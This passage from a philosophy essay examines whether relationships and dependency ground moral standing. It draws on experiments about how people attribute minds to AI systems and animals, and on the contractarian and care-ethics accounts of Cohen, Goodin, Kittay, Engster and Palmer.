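If a change in relationship makes a difference, it is still unclear why. Suppose a family takes in a piglet, and six months later they can't bear to eat it. They may care about the pig because living with it convinced them that it feels more than they had supposed. Singer could accept this explanation. Or they may have grown fond of the pig first and then persuaded themselves that it was sensitive, as Gunkel would expect. Or they may care about it more without having changed their opinion of its mind. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have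 to measure beliefs about minds as well as moral concern.

### Paintings by a machine

*On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* reports two experiments that Gabriel Lima and three colleagues ran in 2021, before chatbots like ChatGPT became popular. Both experiments were based on the ideas of Gunkel and Coeckelbergh and used an AI program that generates pictures resembling modern paintings.

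In the first experiment, 140 Americans put a price of up to $10,000 on each of ten pictures. They also rated the program's mind on scales from 0 to 4, including how far it could experience happiness. Half did this before seeing the pictures and half afterwards. Those who had already seen the pictures rated its capacity for experience at 0.42 on average, and the others rated it at 0.25. The difference was 0.25 standard deviations (d = 0.25), where psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. It could well be due to chance, but a small effect remains possible, because an experiment with 140 people can reliably detect only a medium effect. Detecting an effect of 0.25 reliably would have taken about 500 people.

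The second experiment, with 263 people, tested Coeckelbergh's suggestion that a machine might have indirect standing because people value it. After pricing each picture, participants saw the value other people had supposedly given it. Some groups saw the real figures, while others saw figures that had been tripled or cut to a third. Everyone also answered questions such as how far the program deserved moral consideration or could have rights. The average answer was 1.17 out of 4, with no significant difference between the groups.

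Lima and colleagues also found that, in the first experiment, people who rated the program's mind before seeing the pictures priced them at $2,149 on average, while the others priced them at $3,244 (d = 0.55). They infer that thinking about a machine's lack of mind affects how people deal with it, so relational and property-based accounts may be intertwined. This evidence is weak because the price of a picture doesn't measure moral concern and the difference didn't recur in the second experiment. There was also no comparison group that answered unrelated questions first, so perhaps any set of questions would have lowered the prices.

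The experiments are also weak evidence against Gunkel, because people who spend a few minutes pricing pictures hardly form a relationship with the program that made them. Lima and colleagues acknowledge that their task may not have simulated the social interactions Gunkel and Coeckelbergh have in mind.

### Stories about a robot called Ray

*From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* (Banks, 2021) came closer to a social encounter. In this survey, 442 Americans watched a video of one of three robots, each introducing itself as Ray. They then wrote short stories in which a human treated Ray in a given way, such as with care, loyalty or unfairness. In some stories, people ask Ray how it is doing, or defend it when someone cuts in front of it in a queue. In another, Ray arrives at a deli in a party of four, and the hostess asks if they are a party of three, apparently not counting Ray.

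Banks concludes that people see robots as moral patients largely according to whether they maintain or play down the boundary between humans and machines. In the stories, people who treat the robot Ray well usually befriend it or otherwise bring it into human society, while those who treat it badly exclude it or remind it that it is an object. This fits the relational description, because the writers often treated including or excluding Ray as a moral matter in itself. But treating Ray well also included acknowledging its consciousness and intelligence, so we can't use the stories to separate the role of relationships from that of beliefs about minds.

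Banks's survey doesn't measure how many people think a robot can be wronged. The instructions for stories about harm asked participants to imagine someone disregarding Ray's "physical, mental or emotional well-being", and Banks excluded answers that rejected the premise entirely. The survey also provides no effect sizes, since Banks didn't set out to compare groups.

### Animals as food

Research on animals provides better evidence, because experimenters can change an animal's place in human life by changing one sentence. In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 959 American meat-eaters to repeat a 2012 experiment by Brock Bastian and colleagues. Each participant saw pictures of a cow and a lamb. According to the captions, one would move to other paddocks and eat grass, while the other would go to an abattoir and be sold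 as meat in supermarkets. Participants rated how far each animal had fifteen mental capacities, including pain, joy and planning, on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, they gave the animal bound for the abattoir 4.66 and the other 4.81 (d = 0.30). The original experiment, with 66 people, had found a slightly larger effect (d = 0.40).

The difference is small, but the captions contained no evidence about either animal's mind, and a plan to kill a cow doesn't change what it can feel. The participants seem to have adjusted their beliefs to fit what people were going to do to the animal, much as Gunkel would predict. Jacobs and colleagues think this happens because people who care about animals but eat them feel less uncomfortable if they believe the animals have simpler minds.

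This experiment measured beliefs about minds, not moral concern. In another part of the survey, participants rated a selection of 32 animals, and they usually thought it more wrong to eat the animals they credited with more mind (r = 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). But people who credited animals in general with more mind were only somewhat more likely than others to think that eating animals is wrong (r = 0.24).

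Two older experiments measured moral concern itself. In 2011, Boyka Bratanova, Steve Loughnan and Brock Bastian had people read about an unfamiliar animal in a distant country. Classing the animal as food made people think it less able to suffer, which in turn lowered their concern for it. In an earlier experiment, Loughnan and other colleagues found that people who had just eaten beef jerky rated the moral status of cows lower, a result that *Edible agents with perceptible minds* also reports. According to *Animals Like Us*, eating meat lowered the standing people gave animals and, indirectly, how capable of feeling pain they thought animals were. The 2011 experiment suggests that beliefs about suffering change first, as a follower of Singer would expect, while the beef jerky experiment suggests that concern changes first, as Gunkel would expect. Neither can settle the order, because people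 gave both ratings in one sitting and one rating could have influenced the other.

*Animal Like Us* cites a finding by Ang and colleagues that meat-eaters credit animals raised for meat with less mind than pets. *Animal Images Database* reports that people who keep companion animals credit such animals with richer mental lives than people without them do. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the relationship. Pets and farm animals mostly belong to different species, and someone who already thinks dogs are sensitive is more likely to get one. Owners may also know their animals better. A fairer comparison would use rabbits, since some families keep them as pets and others eat them.

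### What makes people care about an AI system?

Several recent experiments on AI have varied the system's features rather than people's relationships with it. In a 2024 experiment by Ali Ladak and colleagues with 1,163 participants, people gave an AI system more moral consideration if it had a physical body, showed helpful social behaviour, made its own decisions or expressed emotion. *Alignment Is Not Enough* takes this as direct support for a relational approach, because people relied on social and behavioural cues, not on verified consciousness. But people always rely on cues to judge what others feel, so a participant may care about an AI system that expresses emotion because she thinks it has emotions. All four features also belong to the system whether or not she has any relationship with it.

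*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) also found that people's moral judgments about AI systems were associated with how much mind they saw in them. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) tested whether beliefs about minds can cause such judgments. In the four experiments of *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, 2,702 participants read about an imaginary artificial assistant called Corion. In the first, 254 Americans read either that Corion could turn itself on and change its own goals or that it couldn't. Those who read about an autonomous Corion were more inclined to agree that robots and AIs deserve respectful treatment (d = 0.44) and that fairness considerations apply to them (d = 0.33).

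The second experiment, with 256 people, described Corion either as enjoying a cool breeze or as feeling nothing. Participants who read that Corion could feel agreed more that fairness applies to robots and AIs (d = 0.26), but the effect on views about how robots and AIs should be treated narrowly missed statistical significance (d = 0.24). Across all four experiments, describing Corion as sentient increased moral consideration more than describing it as autonomous. The questions were about robots and AIs in general, and the effects might have been larger if the questions had been about Corion. No participant dealt with Corion, so the experiments show that a change in beliefs about a mind can increase moral concern without any relationship.

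Studies disagree about which beliefs about an animal's mind affect how people treat it. *Animal Images Database* reports that people give an animal more moral consideration if they think it can either reason or feel. *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind* found that seeing an animal as able to feel reduced violence against it for human purposes, but seeing it as able to think and plan made no difference after controlling for beliefs about feeling.

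Relationships can also change beliefs about an AI system's mind. A 2017 paper states one such finding in its title, *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, and Pauketat and colleagues cite evidence that people attribute more mind to a robot after imagining others treating it kindly. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) reports an influence in the other direction, with perceptions of an AI's mind affecting how companionable it seems. Both effects could occur in the same person. A man who thinks a chatbot understands him is more likely to befriend it, and the friendship may then strengthen his belief.

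But many people may refuse to believe that an AI system has a mind, whatever it does. In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, a preprint by Ladak and Lucius Caviola, 3,455 people across five experiments imagined interacting with future AI systems that looked and behaved exactly like humans. On average, they attributed very little consciousness to these systems. According to the episode description of *People Won't Believe AI Is Conscious*, an interview with Caviola on the podcast Am I?, most people in his studies judged even digital copies of human brains less morally significant than an ant. Emotional bonding reportedly "helps, but not enough", but the description gives no figures for this effect.

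Clara Colombatto of the University of Waterloo says, by contrast, that most of the public already regards AI as conscious. The findings are compatible if most people think AI systems are slightly conscious and few think they are more conscious than that.

If people deny standing to a system that behaves exactly like a friend because they think it has no mind, its social role is not enough for them to grant it standing. That would support Köhler's claim that judgments about moral status tend to follow judgments about minds. Gunkel could reply that these people only imagined the system, while the soldiers who held a funeral for the robot Boomer had served with it.

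Beliefs about minds don't fully explain people's moral judgments, however. Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025), in *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, asked 472 people in three studies about torturing and killing humans and animals. People thought it worse to torture an animal than to kill it, but for humans this difference was much smaller or reversed. Beliefs about minds explained part of the contrast, but participants also had an aversion to the loss of human lives that those beliefs didn't explain. Belonging to the same species is a much weaker relation than friendship, but this aversion is some evidence that a relation can affect moral judgment directly.

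### When a relationship lowers concern

Even a perfect description of how people ascribe standing wouldn't show that they ascribe it correctly, and they probably don't in the case of the cow bound for the abattoir. A relational theorist could say that the cow's role as food lowers its standing, but the participants also thought it had less of a mind than an animal bound for another paddock, and the captions gave them no reason to think so. Someone who cares less about the cow because she thinks it has less of a mind is making a mistake. She could recognize this without accepting Singer's theory, since she already thinks that the cow's mind matters.

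The same bias could affect cases where a relationship raises concern, which relational theorists might prefer to rely on. A woman who has been kind to a robot may see a mind in it because that makes sense of her kindness, just as a man who eats beef may see less of a mind in a cow because that makes him more comfortable eating meat. Anyone would need a reason to trust her judgment and dismiss his.

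One possible reason is that some relationships give people evidence about a being's mind, whereas the man learns nothing about the cow's mind by eating beef. But this doesn't help the woman much if she, like the nursing home resident with her seal, can't tell whether the robot feels anything even after knowing it for a long time.

Familiarity can also come with a motive for ignoring the evidence. *What will society think about AI consciousness?* (Caviola, Sebo and Birch, 2025) draws on attitudes to animals and includes economic factors among the influences on whether people see others as conscious. A farmer who has kept pigs for thirty years knows far more about them than most people, but he would lose his income if he stopped sending them to slaughter.

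## How does Cohen connect moral standing with dependency?

The philosopher Andrew I. Cohen takes a contractarian approach in "Dependent Relationships and the Moral Standing of Nonhuman Animals" (2008). This approach looks unpromising for anyone who wants to protect animals, because it bases morality on an agreement that rational agents make for mutual advantage, and a pig can't agree to anything. David Gauthier, whose *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the best-known modern version of contractarianism, concluded that animals "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He said the same about people born with severe disabilities.

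Cohen (2016) thinks Gauthier underestimated contractarianism. *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* argues that contractarians can justify decent treatment for many animals, and that some beings may have more standing than others. In a contractarian theory, an animal's dependency can be one reason for people to agree to protect it, but it can't give the animal standing without an agreement.

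### Measuring standing

According to Zucchetti's master's thesis on contract theories, *Animal Rights and Moral Vegetarianism* (2019), Cohen describes moral standing as relational, scalar and unilateral. He uses "relational" to mean only that at least one other being owes a duty to the being with standing, and "unilateral" to mean that the being with standing need not owe anything in return. For example, a woman who keeps a dog owes it food, even though the dog owes her nothing.

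In *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts*, Cohen (2008) measures a being's moral standing in three separate ways: how many agents owe it something, how many considerations they owe it, and how stringently they owe them. A duty is more stringent when fewer reasons can excuse someone from it. If the woman must feed her dog even when she is tired, busy or short of money, her duty is more stringent than if any of these would excuse her.

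Suppose the two dogs from the same litter live in a town with 1,000 adults. Each adult owes it to both dogs not to be cruel to them, as long as this costs no more than $100. The two adults in the family also owe food, shelter and veterinary care to their own dog, at a cost of up to $2,000.

| | Family's dog | Feral dog |
|---|---|---|
| People who owe it something | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Most considerations that any one person owes it | 4 | 1 |
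| Highest cost that any one person must bear for it | $2,000 | $100 |

The dogs score equally on the first measure, and the family's dog scores higher on the other two. It therefore has more standing overall, whichever measure matters most.

Other comparisons are harder. Suppose Jack lives in a valley where people who keep dogs owe them food, shelter and veterinary care, at a cost of up to $2,000, but nobody owes anything to anyone else's dog. Jill lives in a town where all 1,000 adults owe every dog freedom from cruelty, at a cost of up to $100, and nobody owes a dog anything more. Jack's dog ranks higher on considerations and stringency because Jack owes it a great deal, but his neighbours could kick it without wronging it. Jill's dog ranks far higher on the number of people who owe it something.

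Cohen assumes for simplicity that all three measures contribute to one quantity, but adds in a note that it might be more complete to keep them separate. Keeping them separate seems better. If we multiplied the three figures for each dog to get a single ranking, Jack's dog would score 6,000 and Jill's dog 100,000. But if Jill's town grew to 10,000 people, her dog's score would rise tenfold, even though the newcomers, by not harming the dog, would only leave it as safe as before. A stranger who meets Jack's dog also needs to know what she owes it, and she couldn't learn that from a total score.

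The measures also imply, oddly, that a woman to whom fifty friends have made promises has more standing than a hermit, because she is owed more. Cohen claims only that contractarians can justify equal standing for persons "in some respects", and he could say that everyone owes the hermit and the woman the same protection against murder and theft. McMahan would say that the two have equal status and that the promises create special obligations. Cohen's measures count these special obligations together with the duties that everyone owes. So when he says that one being has more standing than another, he may not be saying anything that McMahan would deny.

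### Jack, Jill and the cats

In Cohen's contractarian account, the contractors start without any moral rules. They bargain fairly and without coercion, but only because they couldn't reach an agreement otherwise. Contractualists such as John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, by contrast, build moral ideas into the situation in which people choose their rules.

Those who take part in the agreement have primary moral standing, a term Cohen develops from the work of Christopher Morris. Each gives up the freedom to harm the others in return for the same restraint from them. Cohen sees little evidence that animals can agree to this, but he thinks they can have secondary moral standing. By his definition, a being has secondary standing "when a contractor insists on such standing and another party agrees to extend it" (quoted in Crescenzo, 2016, a doctoral dissertation on justice for animals).

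In a hypothetical case, two neighbours, Jack and Jill, are working out terms for living side by side. Jack wants to be free to shoot at cats, and Jill wants the cats safe. This freedom is worth $20 a year to Jack, while Jill would give up $300 a year to protect the cats, and both gain thousands from cooperating. Jack will do better by accepting her demand, perhaps in return for some concession, than by refusing it. Once he has agreed, he has a duty to the cats. Jill's demand explains why he has this duty, but on Cohen's view he owes it to the cats and not to her.

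The agreement depends on Jill caring about someone other than herself. Some contract theorists assume that contractors don't care how others fare. Cohen drops this assumption because many people do care about animals, and he calls people like Jill "nonhumans' advocates". He thinks secondary standing can be as demanding as primary standing. Advocates can insist on rules that give animals room to move and chances to play, as well as safety from cruelty.

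On this theory, no property is enough by itself to give a being moral standing. Cats can suffer whether or not anyone insists on protecting them, but if nobody did, nobody would owe them anything. Cohen suggests that people may in fact owe nothing directly to Gila monsters, a species of venomous lizard. If it is wrong to torture one, the torturer at most wrongs other human beings. Contractors might still forbid people to destroy Gila monsters needlessly, because the lizards' saliva contains compounds useful for treating diabetes.

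Properties still limit what the contractors can give standing to. In a 2007 article, Cohen considered the objection that they could give it to anything they liked, including inanimate objects. Zucchetti reports that he replied that an inanimate object has no interests, so nobody can harm or benefit it and there is nothing to claim on its behalf. This excludes Müller's pencils, and also the family's robot if nothing can be good or bad for it. Interests are therefore necessary for standing but not sufficient. Cohen still needs to know which beings have interests, so he faces the same questions about lobsters as everyone else.

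Secondary standing also leaves open how to resolve conflicts between human and animal welfare. Cohen expects contractors to favour humans and to discount the welfare of some or all animals. The contractors might forbid unnecessary harm to animals, so Jack couldn't starve a cat for fun but could swerve into one to avoid a child. Cohen thinks they would agree on rules for most ordinary conflicts, though the rules might not cover tragic cases or might be inconsistent in them.

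### What dependency adds

Jill might care just as much about tigers she has never met as about the cats next door, so nothing in the agreement about cats requires dependency. But the contractors also have to settle which animals they are protecting, whether they are protecting every animal of a given type, and whether the protection binds everyone with the same stringency. Cohen refers readers to his article on dependent relationships for themes of this kind. Within his theory, an argument from dependency could run as follows:

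1. People owe an animal whatever they would owe it under rules that contractors would accept.
2. If an animal depends on someone, it will fare badly when that person neglects it, so anyone who cares about it has a strong reason to demand a rule against neglect.
3. People who want to keep animals can usually follow such a rule at a cost they are willing to bear.
4. Therefore contractors have reason to agree that people owe care to the animals that depend on them.

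The second premise explains why some people owe more than others. The family controls its dog's food and has fenced the dog in, so it can't look for scraps. A rule requiring the family to feed the dog will get it fed, whereas a rule requiring every stranger to feed it would burden 1,000 people for one meal. A neighbour who agrees to look after the dog for a week owes it meals for that week. Strangers might have to accept a weaker rule against poisoning the dog or letting it out, because the family can't watch it all day.

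Differences in dependency could also affect how stringent a duty is. A caged hamster will die within days if its owner forgets about it, while a cat that roams outdoors can catch mice. People who care equally about both animals have reason to accept fewer excuses from the hamster's owner.

A rule that people want for other dogs could also protect the feral dog. A stranger who meets a dog on the road often can't tell whether anyone keeps it, so the family has a reason to demand that nobody be cruel to any dog. But that rule doesn't get the feral dog fed in a hard winter. Contractors who cared enough about strays could agree to share the cost of feeding them, but they would be acting on the dog's need, because it has no keeper to hold responsible.

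Kimberly K. Smith gives dependency a more direct role in her contract theory, which Crescenzo also discusses. She holds that animals join a political community when they form relationships of care and dependence, or family relationships, with members who realise that the animals have a good of their own. Pets are the clearest examples, and pests are not members. Strays and feral animals are borderline, so Smith would decide about them case by case. She also counts livestock as members and condemns industrial farming, but she doesn't think slaughtering animals violates the relationship if people have treated them well.

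Dependency can thus make an animal a member without protecting its life. Cohen's theory may give livestock even less. A pig on an industrial farm depends on people more completely than most pets do, but the contractors will protect it only if enough of them care. Suppose that the pigs' advocates would pay $5,000 a year for the pigs to live outdoors, and that the farmer would lose $50,000 by agreeing. He will refuse, and his customers may prefer cheap bacon. Cohen accepts that advocates' demands may carry too little weight to give the others a reason to agree, in which case the kind of bargaining that protected the cats would leave the pigs indoors.

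### Is the standing arbitrary?

The pigs can suffer at least as much as the cats, so it seems arbitrary to protect only the cats. Cohen largely accepts that favoured animals may do better than others. He claims only that contractarians can give some animals standing, not that they must include all animals or treat them equally.

Cohen adds that advocates may need sound arguments, backed by ecological, economic or psychological evidence, to persuade others, which makes the outcome depend less on whim. If Jill can show Jack that cats keep rats out of his barn, he has a reason of his own to protect them. But such evidence won't help an animal that is no use to anyone. On Cohen's theory, the person who secretly beats DeGrazia and Millum's bird to death wrongs it only if contractors would have insisted on protecting birds like it. Most people would think the bird had been wronged without considering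 what contractors would have insisted on.

Cohen's theory does have an advantage over theories that base standing on how people actually treat a being. The agreement is hypothetical, so a whole society can be wrong about what its members would accept. A town might allow dog fights only because nobody has raised the matter, even though opponents hate the fights far more than supporters enjoy them. The town's hypothetical contractors would probably agree to a ban, so the people who run the fights already wrong the dogs. But the contractors have the preferences of real people, so if nobody in the town minded the fights, the dogs would have no claim against being made to fight.

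Infants may seem to face the same danger. Peter Carruthers, a contractualist who denies that animals have standing, gives two reasons for protecting humans who aren't rational. Parents couldn't bring themselves to comply with rules that left their children unprotected, and sorting humans by rationality would invite abuse, because there is no sharp line between a baby and an adult. These reasons also help an infant whose parents don't love her, since the rule that other parents want for their own children covers her too. Carruthers thinks that attachment to pets varies too much between cultures to support a similar rule. Cohen can reply that the agreement may vary too, because he allows its terms to change with the contractors and their circumstances.

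### Does it lapse?

If the agreement can change, cats could presumably lose their standing. If everyone who cares about them died or lost interest, Jack would have no reason to keep accepting a rule against shooting at them. In her 2013 critique of secondary standing, Julia Tanner calls it fragile for this reason. She also doubts that contractors would put a third party's interests ahead of their own.

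The second doubt is less serious. Jill only has to care about the cats' safety more than Jack cares about shooting at them; she doesn't have to put the cats ahead of herself. People who pay large veterinary bills plainly care about animals at some cost to themselves.

Cohen had already argued in 2007 that "secondary" moral standing isn't second-class. An infant also needs someone else to press her claims, and people can owe her consideration as directly and as strongly as they owe it to an adult. He is right about strength, but Tanner's complaint is that secondary standing is insecure. A claim can be strong now and still be easy to lose, just as a tenant with one month left on his lease has as good a right to lock his door as one with ten years left, but can't count on being there next year.

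Primary standing isn't fully secure either. An adult who develops dementia may lose the ability to bargain and will then depend, as the cats do, on someone else to insist on their protection. Contractors know they could develop dementia themselves, which gives them a selfish reason to protect people who have it. They have no such reason to protect cats, since they will never become cats.

### Does it protect animals only indirectly?

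Crescenzo thinks that what Cohen calls direct standing is really indirect. The argument is roughly this:

1. A being has direct standing only if people agree to protect it for its own sake.
2. Cohen's contractors agree to protect animals in order to respect one another's preferences.
3. Therefore the animals have only indirect standing.

To support this, Crescenzo substitutes women for dogs in a passage where Cohen says that dogs' standing depends on the weight of the contractors' preferences. Men who reasoned about women in this way would be trying to satisfy one another rather than recognising anyone's dignity.

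The first premise is mistaken because a person's motive for accepting or fulfilling a duty doesn't determine to whom he owes it. A man who repays a loan only because he fears the courts still owes the money to his creditor. Similarly, Jack could owe it to the cats to spare them even if he agreed to do so only to please Jill. The second premise is only half true, since Jill makes her demand for the cats' sake.

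Who can release Jack from his duty depends on whom he owes it to. If he had merely promised Jill not to shoot at her cats, she could release him whenever she liked. If he owes the duty to the cats, she can't, just as a mother can't give a stranger permission to hurt her child. Cohen therefore needs an agreement under which neither Jack nor Jill can release the other. Such an agreement is possible, but the two of them could still change the rule together, and the cats would have no say.

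Cohen can also answer the comparison with women, because women can bargain and so have primary standing. But Crescenzo could have made the comparison with people with severe cognitive disabilities instead. It is hard to believe that a man who will never be able to bargain has a claim not to be tortured only because somebody else would insist on it. This is a strong objection to Cohen's explanation of why the man has standing, even if Cohen is right that others owe their duties to the man himself.

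Crescenzo's other criticism is that the conditions of the bargain, fairness and freedom from coercion, are moral constraints, even though Cohen presents them as practical ones. Suppose that contractors agree under these conditions that anyone may harm another person if the gain is great enough. Cohen must either accept this rule as binding or say that the bargaining was unfair, and his only evidence of unfairness would be that the rule is immoral.

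A contractarian can reply that rational people would be unlikely to accept such a rule, because each of them might be the one who gets hurt. This reply doesn't extend to animals, because no contractor risks being harmed by a rule that lets people harm pigs for a large enough gain. The contractors could accept that rule even if they bargained perfectly fairly with one another.

### Dependency without a contract

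Someone could connect duty with dependency without relying on the contract. In *Care ethics and animal welfare*, Engster (2006) argues that people take on duties to care for animals by making the animals depend on them for survival and basic well-being. Engster doesn't base these duties on an agreement.

Suppose a man abandons his old dog in a forest. On a view like Engster's, he wrongs the dog because he made it dependent on him and then left it. On Cohen's theory, he wrongs the dog only if contractors would have accepted a rule against abandoning it. But their most obvious reason for demanding such a rule is that abandonment is terrible for a dog that can't feed itself. If that is a good enough reason for the man not to leave the dog, he has that reason whether or not anyone would have demanded a rule.

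A contractarian would answer that the dog's suffering doesn't by itself give the man a reason, because he may not care about it. The agreement gives him one, since he benefits from other people's restraint and they offer it on terms that include looking after his dog. This attracts anyone who thinks moral duties must appeal to the interests or concerns of the people they bind. For the same reason, the theory gives little to animals whose advocates have little to bargain with.

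The argument from dependency therefore doesn't require contractarianism, and neither do Cohen's three measures, which count duties regardless of their source. But those who reject contractarianism can't say that the man owes the dog care because he would have agreed to provide it. They have to explain why the dog's dependence on him gives him a duty he may never have wanted.

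## Does being dependent give a being moral standing?

A man who abandons his old dog in a forest does something terrible, and surely part of the reason is that the dog depends on him. There are two ways to explain this. The dog may already count morally because it can suffer, and its dependence may explain why this man in particular has to look after it. McMahan could accept this explanation, and would call the man's duty a special obligation. Alternatively, the dog may count morally because it is dependent, and only in that case would dependency be a source of moral standing.

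We can tell these explanations apart by imagining that the dependence ends. After a car crash, a woman in hospital can't eat, wash or turn over without help, and her nurses owe her that help. A year later she has recovered and lives alone. The nurses no longer owe her that help, but killing her would be just as wrong as before, so her recovery ended their duties to care for her without affecting her moral standing.

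### Protecting the vulnerable

People often explain special obligations by consent. On this view, a businessman has duties to his partner because he agreed to them, and parents have duties to their child because they chose to have one. *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities* (Goodin 1985) argues that these duties come from the other person's vulnerability. The blog post *The Vulnerability Principle* states Goodin's principle roughly as follows: the more B depends on A's choices, or is especially vulnerable to them, the greater A's special responsibility to protect B's interests.

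Goodin holds that a being is always vulnerable to some threat and to some agent. If a passenger on a plane stops breathing, he is vulnerable to suffocation and to anyone on board who could revive him. The post uses this example to show why a doctor on the plane has a stronger responsibility to help than a philosopher with no medical training, who may be excused because he wouldn't know what to do. For Goodin, dependence is vulnerability to what others fail to do. The passenger depends on the doctor because he will die if she doesn't help.

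The principle also explains why someone must look after a baby, whether or not anyone has agreed to. *Parental Responsibility*, another post on the same blog, quotes Goodin as saying that this responsibility comes from the child's vulnerability, though each society decides who will take it on, usually the biological parents.

Goodin uses this theory to argue for duties beyond the family, because far more people are vulnerable to our choices than have ever received a promise from us. According to the publisher's description of *Protecting the Vulnerable*, he treats state welfare services as morally equal to what people do for family and friends, and extends the principle to animals and natural environments.

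Under the principle, people should protect the interests of those who are vulnerable to them. This presupposes that those others have interests that matter, so it does not make vulnerability the reason they count morally. The principle also needs an account of which interests deserve protection. A burglar hiding in a wardrobe is vulnerable to the homeowner, who could ring the police, but she has no responsibility to protect his interest in getting away.

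### The dependent and the caregiver

Kittay defines a dependent as someone who needs care and is "unable either to survive or to thrive without attention to basic needs". She calls the person who provides this care a dependency worker, even if nobody pays her. A woman looking after a newborn may have to give up her job, and then she needs a partner, an employer or the state to support them both. Kittay calls this secondary dependence. She argues that theories picturing society as an association of equals overlook both the dependent and the caregiver, because a woman who is responsible for a baby can't compete or bargain as if she had only herself to think about.

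Dependents also need more from other people than not being harmed. Norlock, in *I Don't Want the Responsibility*, illustrates Kittay's point with her baby nephew. If he spits up and starts to cry while she is minding him, she has to clean him up and comfort him, not just refrain from hurting him.

Norlock applies the same analysis to pets. An owner who locks his dog in the house all day, with only the food and water he has put out, has made it dependent on him. But Norlock reports that in 2002 Kittay thought animals didn't need the full kind of care that humans need. Kittay suggested it may be enough to say that harming animals is wrong because of how it affects the person who does it, which is close to Kant's view of the man who shoots his dog.

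Norlock disagrees with Kittay about this, but Kittay's position shows that she did not then think dependency was enough for moral standing. If she had, she would have had to give standing to the dog locked in the house. Her argument for including people with severe cognitive disabilities is separate and is based on family ties.

### Making animals dependent

Engster comes closer to deriving standing from dependency, at least for humans. His argument can be shortened to this:

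1. Everyone wants to survive, to develop basic abilities and to avoid pain.
2. Nobody can do so without care from other people, certainly not in infancy.
3. Anyone who seeks this care implies that people who are able to help ought to help humans in need.
4. Everyone has sought such care.
5. Therefore everyone who is able to help owes care to other humans in need, unless giving it would put the helper in serious danger or harm others who depend on the helper.

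An infant who will never be able to reason has the same claim to care as any other infant. Engster treats her as a central case of what people owe each other, but she is a difficult exception for anyone who thinks moral standing requires rationality.

The third step is doubtful. A drowning man who shouts for help may simply be begging, and a crying baby isn't asserting any principle. Even if the argument succeeds, it seems to give the wrong reason. Someone who lets a baby starve may be a hypocrite, since other people once fed him, but what he does is wrong mainly because of what happens to the baby.

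Engster thinks this argument doesn't cover animals because they don't necessarily depend on human care. Yet he also says that laying hens released into the wild would be easy prey and would probably starve or freeze in winter. These hens need human care much as toddlers do, because people have bred them that way. Engster could reply that his principle covers only "creatures like us", but then he would be excluding the hens for being unlike humans, not for being independent.

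Engster thinks that people owe animals sympathy, since animals need food and shelter and try to avoid pain, as humans do. Someone who passes a cat drowning in a pond should pull it out, though he considers this less than a duty. People take on a duty to an animal when they make it dependent on them, and how much they owe it varies with how dependent it is. The owner of a cat that never leaves a city flat is responsible for all its needs. A farmer with a barn cat may owe it only water on hot days and a warm place to sleep in winter.

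Engster says that people who make an animal dependent and then neglect it contradict themselves, because they accept that food and shelter are good for it. This isn't quite right, since a callous owner can admit that food is good for his dog and not care. A better objection to the neglect is that he has locked the door, which keeps the dog from finding food elsewhere.

Engster concludes from this that people must abolish factory farming. When he was writing in 2006, American factory farms raised more than eight billion chickens and about 100 million pigs a year, and most of the chickens lived in cages that gave each bird a space of about six inches by eight. He is less sure about killing animals that have lived well, because killing is contrary to caring, but few of these animals would have lived if nobody had wanted to eat them, and he thinks reasonable people can disagree about this. His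 theory still gives a pig on an industrial farm more protection than Cohen's contract does, because the farmer's duty doesn't depend on how much the pig's advocates would pay.

Tom Regan doubted that an ethic of care could help animals that nobody cares about. He asked what in it could move people to consider individuals outside "the existing circle of their valued interpersonal relationships". Engster can reply that people have duties to animals they have made dependent, whether or not they value the relationship. He holds factory farm owners and workers primarily responsible, and shoppers secondarily so because they buy the meat.

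That is a good answer for farm pigs. But nobody has made a wild boar dependent, so for the boar Engster can only appeal to sympathy. He argues that there is no good reason to limit sympathy to humans when animals have such similar needs. He may be right, but this argument rests on what animals are like rather than on whether we have made them dependent.

### Drowning wildebeest and neglected horses

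Palmer (2010), in *Animal Ethics in Context*, describes what she calls the laissez-faire intuition, the widespread belief that people should look after domesticated animals and leave wild ones alone. She introduces it with two cases. In 2007 thousands of migrating wildebeest drowned while crossing the Mara River in Kenya, and hardly anyone thought the tourists watching should have helped. People reacted very differently when a family in Buckinghamshire neglected 146 horses, ponies and donkeys, 32 of which died.

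Wildebeest and horses probably suffer in much the same way, so a theory based only on capacities would have difficulty explaining why people owe help to the horses and not the wildebeest. Palmer bases duties not to harm animals on their capacities, but bases duties to assist them on human responsibility for their vulnerability. A tourist who shot a wildebeest for fun would violate a duty not to harm. People owe the horses help because they bred them and fenced them in, but they did not cause the wildebeest to be in the river. If a new road had forced the herd to cross at a more dangerous place, Palmer's theory would probably require people to help, although the animals' capacities would be the same.

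Palmer compares breeding animals with having children. A couple who have a baby bring a vulnerable and dependent being into existence, so they owe it care that they don't owe to every child. But in *Attfield and Animals* she writes, "I'm not suggesting that moral status itself is based on relations". In her view, the baby and the animal already have moral status because of their capacities.

A consequentialist, who judges actions or practices by their results, might say that people should usually feed pets first simply because pets are less able to feed themselves. Palmer replies with the example of a hungry house cat and hungry mice that have chewed their way into the house. Feeding the mice might do as much good as feeding the cat, but Palmer thinks the cat has a claim that the mice don't have, because the owner brought it into the house and confined it there.

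The cat probably has a stronger claim, but that doesn't show that wild animals have no claim to help. Hedberg makes this objection in *Animals, Relations, and the Laissez-Faire Intuition*, using an example from the philosopher Thomas Pogge. If astronomers discovered people starving on Venus, and we could help them with little sacrifice, we would have some duty to do so even though we hadn't caused their hunger.

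Palmer accepts that people should rescue a stranger's drowning child. Her explanation is that all humans belong to a global community, linked by trade, politics and communication. Hedberg answers that the Venusians don't belong to this community, and that it would have been wrong to let a child drown centuries ago, before any such community existed. He thinks people should rescue the child because her death would be very bad and they can easily prevent it.

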